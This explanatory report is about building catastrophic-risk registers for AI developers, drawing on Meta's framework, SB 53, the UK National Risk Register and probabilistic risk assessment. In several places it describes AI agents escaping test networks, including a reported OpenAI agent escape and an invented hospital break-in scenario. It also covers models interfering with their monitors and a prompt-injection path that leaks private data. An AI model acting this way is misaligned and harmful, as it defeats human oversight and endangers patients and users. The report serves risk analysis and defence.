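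| "Proliferation of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" | Small groups with low or moderate skill become able to do difficult scientific work. | Advanced scientific knowledge |
| "Loss of ability to monitor AI behavior during operation" | A model disables or corrupts the systems that watch it. | Recognising monitors and interfering with them |

The main benefit of this method is focus. Meta argues that the disasters worth preventing change less than models' abilities do, so the list of outcomes should still be useful when the next model arrives. The method also keeps staff from treating every impressive ability as a catastrophe. They can set an ability aside for now if nobody can describe a believable path from it to one of the outcomes.

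However, only the first outcome in the table includes harm to anyone. "Proliferation" means that more people could make a weapon, but someone would still have to use one. The loss-of-control outcome is a failed safeguard. Meta acknowledges this, and its reason is that many of the eventual harms are impossible to foresee, while many of the paths to them involve the same few failures of control. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. That is a sensible way to decide what to test, but it doesn't specify how severe the harm would be. Losing oversight of a customer-service chatbot and losing oversight of agents that run a power grid would count as the same outcome, although the second could kill far more people.

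Critics often objected that the 2025 framework set the bar too high, especially for cyberattacks. Its first cyber outcome was a fully automated break-in at a large organisation with best-practice defences, such as up-to-date software throughout. An agent that killed hundreds of people by breaking into badly defended hospitals would not have met that description. To reach the critical level, a model also had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

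In 2026 Meta lowered its threshold in both respects. The first cyber outcome now covers defences typical for the kind of organisation. The main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor, similar to the wording in SB 53. Meta also now judges whether an outcome is new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so an outcome can count as new even if another company's model already makes it possible. But Meta still defines an "uplift study", an experiment on how much a model helps people, as a comparison with a group that may use existing AI models. If Meta relies heavily on such studies, its test results could still depend on a baseline that shifts as other models improve.

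Meta also weakened the labels on its responses at the same time. The response at the critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change may be smaller than it looks, since the old framework also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk enough. Still, whether a threshold is too high depends partly on what happens when a model crosses it, because a high threshold that stops a project may protect people better than a low one that leads to a few extra filters.

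The objection is weaker for a risk register, because a company can set one threshold for recording a risk and a much higher one for stopping work. A break-in that might kill five people belongs in the register even if the company would halt training only for something far worse.

The 2026 version still has two weaknesses. First, Meta does not put a number on "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss", so two assessors could disagree about whether 60 deaths would count. Second, the numbers it does give apply to test results rather than harm. For example, a model stays at the lowest level for the first two cyber outcomes if it scores below 75% on every category of simple hacking challenge, with ten attempts at each. Testers can use that threshold to decide when to look harder, but a risk owner can't use it to estimate how many people might die.

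The other weakness is that Meta sets no thresholds for some outcomes. It counts only outcomes that are instantaneous or irremediable, and refers gradual harms to other processes in the company. It also investigates a list of "emerging" outcomes but does not yet use them to set thresholds, because the tests are too immature. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 covers, the gradual loss of human oversight, and the failure to contain a model. Three months after Meta published the list, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. Setting no threshold is reasonable where there is no good test, but a register should still include such a risk at full severity and note that nobody can measure it yet.

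### Whose loss counts

An author can have the right number and still misjudge severity by counting the wrong party's loss. Leitner illustrates this with a transistor of a type that has failed before. If it fails in orbit, it disables a detector, and the spacecraft can no longer collect short-wave infrared data. Goddard rates likelihood first and consequence second, each from 1 to 5. This same failure is a 3×3 risk for the mission as a whole, because losing the data does moderate damage to the mission's success, but a 3×5 risk for the team responsible for the infrared instrument, because the team loses everything it was working for.

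Goddard's rule is to describe the consequence for the highest level of the organisation that tracks the risk. This works for a spacecraft because the mission includes the instrument, and its managers can see the whole loss. It works less well for an AI developer, where the highest level is the board and the hospital's patients are outside the company. The board might see 60 deaths as a lawsuit and a delayed product, and could rate that as moderate. The same break-in could then be rated 3×3 for the company and 3×5 for the public (both ratings are invented), and a committee that saw only the company's rating would put it in the middle of the list.

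A register with a single severity scale can also overrate harm to the company. If an agent insulted a head of state on live television, the company might lose its largest contract while nobody outside it suffered any real harm. The register could then rank the insult above the deaths.

Goddard's separate scale for safety prevents this, and AI developers need one for public harm. Goddard's safety category also includes damage to property the project does not own. In one of Leitner's examples, a rocket going off course and damaging a nearby road is a safety risk even if no people are around. SB 53's exclusion of share values has a similar effect, at least for the developer's own shares.

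The public scale should use absolute numbers. If assessors rate harm relative to population size, they can make almost any disaster look minor by choosing a large enough population. For example, sixty deaths would devastate a small town but barely show in a country's annual statistics.

### The consequence in the hacking test, rewritten

At a single hospital, the break-in would probably not reach California's limit. A two-day loss of computers might kill five patients (an invented figure), which is terrible but far below 51 people. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries become plausible if the agents reach a system that many hospitals share. The single-consequence rule therefore calls for two entries. The more severe one, with the same invented facts as before, might read:

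> Version 3 of the agent broke into 11 of 20 copies of hospital systems in May and left the practice network unprompted in 2 of 40 runs. The practice network has an open route to the internet, and nobody watches the agents' traffic at night. One or more agents may therefore gain access to a hospital's computers without permission during the two-week test, which would delay urgent treatment at every hospital that shares those computers and kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients.

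The companion entry has the same cause and event but ends with "leave between 1 and 50 patients dead or seriously injured". The company's legal costs stay in a separate entry.

The author should not replace the two entries with an average, for the same reason that Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and consequence apart. Suppose assessors believe that a break-in has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 100. The average is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9 deaths, far below every limit in this field, even though one break-in in a hundred would kill 100 people, twice California's limit.

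The notes should explain how to count, since the law doesn't:

- **Who counts:** anyone who dies or suffers permanent injury within 30 days because treatment came late, at any hospital the agents reached.
- **One incident:** all break-ins during the two-week test count together.
- **Limits:** the entry is above SB 53's limit for people. It would reach OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm only with thousands of victims.

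Counting all the break-ins together may be stricter than the law requires. A developer's lawyers might argue for counting each hospital separately, but the same number of patients would have died, and the same open route would have let the agents reach every hospital.

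## Choosing between narrow scenarios and broad categories

The hacking-test statement now describes agents that enter computers shared by several hospitals. The same agents might enter the computers of a water company or an ambulance dispatch centre, and they could reach any of these targets by many routes. The developer could write a separate entry for each combination of target and route, a single entry for all of them, or something in between. This choice affects what staff can test, who can be the risk owner and how likely the danger looks.

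### The same test at three widths

The facts in these statements are invented.

| Width | Statement | How staff could check the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Because AI agents are becoming more skilled and have wide access to computers, one or more agents may escape human control, which would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. | No single test would do it. |
| Middle | Because version 3 of the agent can break into copies of hospital systems and the practice network has an open route to the internet, one or more agents may gain access to an outside computer system without permission during the two-week test, which would cut off a vital service and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. | Count how often agents leave the network, and let them attack copies of several kinds of system. |
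| Narrow | Because the server that installs software has a known flaw and a hospital supplier still uses a factory-set password, one or more agents may use both to enter the supplier's patient records during the two-week test, which would delay urgent treatment at 12 hospitals and kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients. | Rebuild the server and the supplier's login page, then run the agent against them 100 times. |

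The narrow statement is the easiest to act on because one engineer can take responsibility for it, fix the flaw, ask the supplier to change the password and rerun the agent to check whether the fixes work.

The narrowest scenario is also the first to go out of date. The supplier may change its password without telling anyone, and the agents may find another flaw as quickly as OpenAI's agents did in July. A risk register full of fixed flaws would then look reassuring even though agents were still escaping.

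Detail can also be dangerous. Anyone who reads the narrow statement learns how to get into a hospital supplier. A statement about biological weapons that named a pathogen and the laboratory step where novices usually fail would be more dangerous. The developer has to restrict who reads such entries, so fewer people can spot mistakes in them.

The broad statement will still be true next year, the company can publish it, and it covers routes nobody has thought of. But "escape human control" is as ambiguous as "loss of control", so estimates of its likelihood are hard to compare. No single manager can own the entry either, because the remedies involve the people who train the models, run the network and approve the tests. If an engineer closes the open route, the rating will probably stay the same, since that route was a small part of what the entry covers.

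Most published safety frameworks are closer to the broad end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. It found that the frameworks tend to concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyber offence, and that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The grades cover only public commitments, so a company may do more in private, but a company with broad headings is not necessarily searching for everything that could fall under them.

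A list of risk categories can discourage people from looking for risks it omits. Ziosi and colleagues report Koessler and Schuett's view that taxonomies of AI risk reduce blind spots and give people a shared understanding of the dangers, but can misleadingly seem complete when there is little data to check them against.

### Detail makes a scenario seem likelier

A narrow event can never be more likely than a broad event that contains it. For example, whenever agents enter a hospital supplier's system through a flawed server, they also enter an outside system.

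People often judge a narrow scenario to be more likely than the broad category that contains it. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 245 students. Half estimated the probability that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The other half estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people that year. Each student chose from nine levels, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The geometric mean, an average that suits answers spread over several powers of ten, was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood. Adding the California earthquake should have lowered the estimate, but it was about 40% higher.

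Professionals made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. One group estimated the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

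Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A flood seems quite likely after a huge earthquake, and that raises people's estimate of the earthquake and flood both happening. The narrow hacking statement can lead readers into the same error. Once they have imagined an agent facing a flawed server with a factory-set password behind it, the break-in seems almost inevitable, and they can easily forget how many things had to be true first.

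A motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above drug addiction. When it also gave his motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. "An agent may break into a website to steal the test answers" could therefore get a higher rating than "an agent may break into a website", although it covers fewer cases.

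Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the narrower category a higher figure. Only 25% of students made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fell into each category, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

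Risk assessors can use both changes. For the hacking test, they could ask, "Out of 1,000 tests like this one, in how many would agents enter any outside system? In how many would they enter a hospital's?" The second number can't be larger than the first, and people are more likely to notice this when they count cases. The experiment used students and an ordinary health question, so the improvement may be smaller for experts thinking about an event that has never happened.

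### Lists raise estimates, and gaps go unnoticed

Rating only a broad category avoids narrow scenarios but introduces another bias. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. "Unpacking" a description by naming some of the possibilities it includes usually raises the estimate.

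In Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, people gave a higher probability to "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. People may have taken the list as a hint from the researcher that those causes matter. To test this explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number, which nobody could mistake for a hint, and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. If the estimates were consistent, the averages for the ten digits would add up to no more than 100%, but they added up to more.

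The effect also occurs with good outcomes. Karmarkar (2022) cites research in which listing the ways a patient might survive raised people's estimates of survival. An assessor can't tell from the effect which estimate is right. Someone who rates "agents enter an outside system" at 1%, then at 3% after reading a list of hospitals, water companies and dispatch centres, may have forgotten those targets the first time or overreacted to them the second.

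In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when the list has gaps. They showed people a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with several major branches removed. They should have given "all other problems" a much larger share of the probability, because it now included the missing causes. They increased it far too little and gave most of the missing causes' probability to the branches they could still see.

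Suppose staff who see a full list of ways out of the practice network attribute 30% of exits to stolen passwords and 10% to "other". If somebody leaves stolen passwords off the list, "other" should rise to 40%. Staff who respond as the car experiment suggests might raise it to only 15% and spread the other 25 percentage points across the listed routes. They would then spend money on those routes and do nothing about stolen passwords.

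These biases push estimates in different directions, so a developer can't correct them all by moving every estimate up or down. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a vivid scenario, and to judge a broad heading less likely than the same heading with a list under it. The total for a list of scenarios can be too high because each one is vivid, or too low because some are missing, and both errors can occur in the same register.

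Tversky and Kahneman's warning about scenarios applies particularly to safety work. They point out that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Most accidents that happen despite good safeguards are of the second kind. No single way past the safeguards is likely, so only someone who considers all the ways together will see how large the risk is.

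### Ten small risks under one limit

Splitting a risk can make it look acceptable even if every estimate is perfect. Suppose a company accepts no risk with a likelihood above 1% a year, and its register contains ten scenarios, each with a likelihood of 0.5% and each ending in more than 50 deaths. Every entry passes. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

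1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

almost five times the limit.

If each of the ten scenarios has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is between 0.5% and 5%, whether or not the scenarios are independent. The lower bound is the chance of the likeliest scenario, and it is reached only if all ten always happen together. The upper bound is the sum of all ten chances, and it is reached only if no two scenarios can happen in the same year.

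For the hacking test, the true figure would probably be inside that range, because the scenarios share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that agents get out and that, if they do, each of ten targets has an independent 10% chance of suffering a deadly attack. Each scenario still has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one is 0.05 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 3.3%. The shared cause reduces the total by a third, but it is still more than three times the limit.

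This can happen without dishonesty. The rule that each statement should have a single consequence already splits the hospital risk into an entry for up to 50 victims and an entry for more than 50. A careful team will also find more routes than a careless one, and giving each route its own entry may make its register look safer. A team that wants to launch a product could split the risk this way on purpose.

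The company can prevent this by applying its limit to the total for each harm, and by estimating that total whenever someone splits an entry. If the total is too hard to estimate, the company can divide the limit among the scenarios instead. For example, ten scenarios with at most 0.1% each can't exceed 1% together, however they depend on one another. This rule is strict, and each new scenario reduces the allowance for the others, but splitting an entry doesn't make the rule easier to meet.

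### The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

The British government faces a similar choice for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The register contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office grouped 89 risks under nine themes, such as cyber and natural hazards, and noted that several risks could belong to more than one theme.

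For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They rate its impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two for malicious acts, because attackers change faster. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses similar methods, stresses that the scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

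The likelihood given for a representative scenario applies only to that scenario, though a reader could easily mistake it for the likelihood of the whole category. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines it as the chance that the reasonable worst case occurs at least once in the assessment period. In 2026 the government gave a likelihood of 5–25% to a scenario in which an unknown pathogen causes a pandemic and up to half the population falls ill. The chance of any new pandemic, including milder ones, must be at least as high. An AI developer that uses representative scenarios should state beside each likelihood whether it applies to the scenario alone or to the whole category.

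An earlier internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, explains how officials chose the scenarios. They preferred generic ones and tried to avoid having several with very similar consequences. They could set a risk aside for later review for any of these reasons:

- its description was too specific to assess
- they had too little evidence to assess it
- a likelier risk had a similar impact
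- its worst case had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years (the guide also gives this as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small)

These rules make sense for a government that has to respond to emergencies. The government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital, for example, needs backup generators whether a storm or a cyberattack cuts off its electricity, so the government loses little by treating these two causes of a blackout as one risk.

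An AI developer is usually trying to prevent the event, so it needs to know each route to it. If it deleted every route whose consequences resembled those of a more likely one, it might close the internet connection but overlook stolen passwords. It should group entries by the safeguard that would stop them rather than by the harm they would do. The rules on likelihood and evidence suit an AI developer even less because, like Goddard's 2% cut-off, they could remove most catastrophes from the register.

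Covid-19 showed how planning around a representative scenario can lead officials to neglect other risks in the same category. Researchers from Cambridge and Oxford told Parliament that the 2017 register had estimated that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. They called this a gross underestimate and argued that it had led officials to plan too much for influenza and too little for new pathogens. In 2021 a House of Lords committee judged the whole system "too inflexible". The register now lists "disease X", a still unknown pathogen, with the highest impact score.

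That entry is a good model for AI. It gives a likelihood band and an assumed share of people who fall ill, without naming the disease or its source, so a hospital can estimate how many staff might be absent. A developer could write a similar entry for "agents cause mass casualties in a way not listed here", though it would have much less history to go on.

Critics have also objected to the word "reasonable". The reasonable worst case is the worst that officials think it makes sense to plan for, and the impact scale stops at 5, so the most extreme possibilities don't appear. This is a serious problem for AI developers, because those possibilities are the reason for having a catastrophic-risk register. Developers can keep a reasonable worst case for drills and tests, but they should add an extreme case with its own likelihood.

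According to the internal guide, officials score only single events. They note combinations of risks but don't score them. "Linked" risks share a cause or cause one another, while "compound" risks have separate causes but make each other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. In the hacking test, a break-in during a winter flu epidemic could kill far more people than one in June, when hospitals have spare beds. A note about this beside the entry is probably enough, because a developer that tried to score every combination would soon have thousands of entries.

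Publication was also disputed. The government says in its 2026 guide that it leaves some highly sensitive matters out of the public register. The Lords committee had called the level of secrecy "unacceptable and unnecessary", and in 2025 the National Preparedness Commission, which studies how ready the country is for crises, found the published assessments "still too vague to compel action". Both complaints are fair, but they are hard to address because details that would help a hospital might also help an attacker. A developer can at least publish its categories and the events within them, and show the detailed scenarios to the people who need to act on them.

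### MIT's 24 categories and the EU's scenarios

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rate 24 broad risks using the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and an intangible loss as large as the collapse of democratic norms.

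The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they do now. Even with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put all 24 above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. MIT's researchers point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks.

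These ratings are a strong sign that many experts are worried, and they are useful for comparing areas. But a developer can't learn from them what will happen. A 10% rating could mean that experts see a 10% chance of one million deaths, or that most of the 10% comes from financial losses. The categories also mix causes, events and consequences. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" are causes, a cyberattack is an event, and inequality is a consequence. One catastrophe could involve all four, for instance if competing companies rushed out a capable model and criminals used it in cyberattacks that hurt the poor most.

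Adding up the ratings would therefore be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if they were independent, but 10% if they overlapped completely. The ratings are compatible with both. Rating 24 separate descriptions may also have raised the experts' individual estimates through the unpacking effect, though the study wasn't designed to measure this.

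The invented hacking test doesn't fit neatly into any category either. MIT files the risk from cyberattacks and weapons under malicious actors and misuse, and its definition begins with "Using AI to develop cyber weapons", but nobody in the hacking test means any harm. The agent's skill would count as a dangerous capability, and the break-in might count as a failure of system safety, so two assessors could file the same event under different categories.

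Ownership of the risks is just as diffuse. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. That is a reasonable basis for policy, but it doesn't identify anyone who could close a network connection or cancel a test.

The EU's Code of Practice combines categories with scenarios. A company that signs it must always consider four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks its model could create. The company then develops scenarios for each risk it has identified, and chooses an appropriate number and level of detail.

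This freedom is sensible, since a fixed number would encourage companies to pad their lists or stop searching when they reached it. But "appropriate" gives a regulator little to enforce. One company might write one scenario for cyber offence and another thirty, and each could defend its choice. These choices would be easier to judge if each company also had to explain which routes its scenarios represent and what it believes they leave out.

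### A layered register for the hacking test

A developer can put broad and narrow entries in the same register if everybody knows how they relate. Each broad category is divided into scenario families, and the scenarios in a family share the same uncertain event and largely the same safeguards. Each family has a few representative scenarios, detailed enough to test, and one entry for routes that nobody has listed. Meta already uses part of this structure, writing threat scenarios under each of its catastrophic outcomes.

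Each number in this invented register is the probability that a two-week test leaves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. They are written as chances in a million because counts make it easier to notice when a part has been given a higher number than the whole.

| Layer | Entry | Chances in a million | Owner and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | AI agents acting without permission cause mass casualties | Total for all families | A senior executive compares the total with the company's limit. |
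| Scenario family | Agents under test gain access to an outside computer system | Up to 60 | The head of testing closes routes, limits passwords and arranges a night watch. |
| Representative scenario | They enter computers that several hospitals share | 20 | A security engineer tests agents on copies and runs a drill. |
| Representative scenario | They enter an ambulance dispatch centre | 10 | The same engineer checks whether the drill works for a faster emergency. |
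| Representative scenario | They enter a water company's controls | 10 | An outside specialist reviews the assumptions about water safety. |
| Unlisted routes | They cause the same harm through any other system | 20 | A separate team looks for routes that the list leaves out. |

The full hospital statement, with its cause, event and consequence, goes in the third row. The table gives only headings for the other rows, which also need complete statements. The narrow statement about the flawed server and the factory-set password doesn't need its own row. It can go on an engineer's list of repairs, in as much detail as necessary, until someone fixes the problems.

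The likelihoods in the last four rows add up to 60, so the family's total can be at most 60. It may be lower, because one escape could reach both a hospital and a water company on the same night. If the limit for the family is 50, the family may fail the test even though every row below it passes easily. Without the row for unlisted routes, the sum would be 40 and the family would pass.

A manager who wants the test to go ahead has a reason to argue that the number for unlisted routes should be 5 instead of 20, and there is no good way to prove them wrong. The best protection is to have somebody outside the testing team set the number and write down the reasons. The company's record can help a little. If agents left the practice network 12 times last year and 3 of those exits used a route nobody had listed (invented figures), a number near zero would be hard to defend. But that record covers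 small incidents, and unlisted routes may make up a larger or smaller share of the routes to mass death.

The company also needs to do real work on the unlisted entry, or it will become a place to put worries that nobody intends to investigate. The entry's owner could pay outsiders to attack the test network without telling them which routes the company has in mind, and could search other companies' incidents for new routes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized incidents rather than the most likely or most severe. These databases are therefore better for finding new routes than for counting how often each is used.

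Even with layers, one scenario can dominate planning, as influenza seems to have done in Britain's pandemic planning. If every drill involves a hospital, staff may build a response that depends on the affected organization having its own computer staff on duty at night, which a small water company may not have. The ambulance and water scenarios are in the register mainly to expose such assumptions. The head of testing should change the representative scenarios from time to time, even if the old ones are still plausible.

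The structure also takes time. A small developer with one risky test might reasonably keep a single entry of medium breadth and a note on what it leaves out. The layers become worthwhile when several teams write entries separately, because then nobody sees the total unless someone is responsible for adding it up.

Sooner or later an agent will escape by a route that nobody had listed. Staff should then give that route its own entry, but they shouldn't automatically subtract its probability from the estimate for unlisted routes. The escape is evidence that the list was less complete than they thought, so that estimate may need to go up.

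## Attaching likelihoods to events that have not happened

The hospital scenario in the layered register has an invented likelihood of 20 in a million. A developer with a real register would need to estimate this kind of number for an event that has never happened. With no past cases to count, staff have to build the number from smaller estimates, some of which they can test, and then tell readers how wrong it might be.

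### What the number refers to

A likelihood needs an event, a period, a number of uses and a list of the safeguards assumed. The number of uses is the easiest to forget, because a chance that is negligible for one run of a model can be large for all of them together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run of an agent has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster, and that customers start five million runs in a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

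1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^5,000,000 ≈ 39%.

Buhl and colleagues also use a limit of one in ten million in their safety case sketch, but per year. A company that met the limit per run and left out the unit would be presenting about one disaster every two years as if it were one every ten million years. Runs of the same model share its flaws, so they aren't fully independent and the true figure is probably somewhat below 39%, but no company should rely on that.

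Other industries set risk limits per unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour in aviation or a reactor-year in nuclear power (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). For AI, their paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that 12 months may fit the business cycle, but warns that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside the period. An entry can cover such cases by counting plots that begin during the year, even if the harm comes later. It should also give the expected number of runs, because a company that doubles its customers roughly doubles a small risk, even if the model stays the same.

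A likelihood can depend as much on the assumed safeguards as on the period it covers. In the MIT survey described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts generally gave lower likelihoods when they assumed practical efforts to reduce the risks. An author who gives a single figure has to state which safeguards they assume are working.

Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

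### Multiplying along a chain

When a disaster takes several steps, its likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C).

Suppose a criminal group has a 0.3 chance of getting useful help from a model. With that help, it has a 0.2 chance of getting into a power company's network. Once inside, it has a 0.1 chance of cutting off the electricity, and a blackout has a 0.05 chance of killing more than 50 people. The product of these invented figures is 0.0003, or 0.03%.

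Errors multiply too. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true probability is 2⁴ = 16 times higher, or 0.48%, and if they are all too high by a factor of two, it is 16 times lower, or about 0.002%. Errors of no more than a factor of two in each estimate can therefore produce a 256-fold range. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but assessors who underestimate a model at one step will probably underestimate it at the next.

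A worse mistake is to estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is very capable, in which case it gets through each of four steps with probability 0.9. Otherwise it gets through each with probability 0.1. The average probability for each step is 0.18, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or about 6.6%, which is more than 60 times as high. It is higher because a model that has got through three steps is probably very capable, and so will probably get through the fourth too.

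*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent. The paper questions this assumption because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Describing every link between the inputs soon takes a lot of work, since five inputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45. For a risk register, a carefully considered chain of two or three steps is usually better than a chain of ten.

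### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have multiplied chains like these for decades in probabilistic risk assessment. They divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results with fault trees and event trees. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. For a nuclear plant, the method gives a probability for each sequence of failures that could damage the reactor core, so engineers can see where another safeguard would help most.

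Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this doesn't transfer directly to AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers whose failure rates engineers know or can model. A modern AI model has no comparable parts, and it can fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its risks to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

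In the adapted version, assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access. They consider harm from things the system does too well and from things it does badly. They also look at features in pairs, because two that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Then they trace paths forwards from these features and backwards from possible harms. In one example, an attacker plants hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant takes in from outside. The assistant later follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger.

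The assessors place each path's likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Software then combines the bands into a report card. The bands are wide because assessors may have grounds for believing that a risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but are unlikely to have grounds for preferring 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 4,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. The original method's long record in nuclear power and aerospace is only weak evidence for the AI version, because the original could use known failure rates for parts. No one can check estimates from the AI version, or from any other method, against real catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues point out that even the records of near misses are poor.

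### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have produced some of the most detailed published estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

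expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers split the chance of success into its own chain of steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They first used past cases and police, government and industry data to estimate the damage without AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two public tests, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

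Nine cybersecurity experts, of the 43 the team had approached, provided the estimates for a model of ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. Each person had to make up to 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight models the team used the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the roles of five different experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers. A computer repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

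With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, most for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. One reason given was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The method also seems to explain part of the decrease, because the AI estimator often replaced a wide, skewed range with a narrow, symmetric one, which lowered the average.

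The ransomware model allows a direct comparison between expert and AI estimates. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The experts also had lapses. One gave a value three times lower than the starting figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

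Agreement among AI estimators is not a good reason to trust them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts do not agree this closely. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger of systems like themselves.

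Relying on human experts has better precedents. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of the approach, cites the American nuclear regulator's use of expert estimates for power plants. Nuclear experts can learn from operating reactors, but nobody has comparable experience of agents that cause mass deaths.

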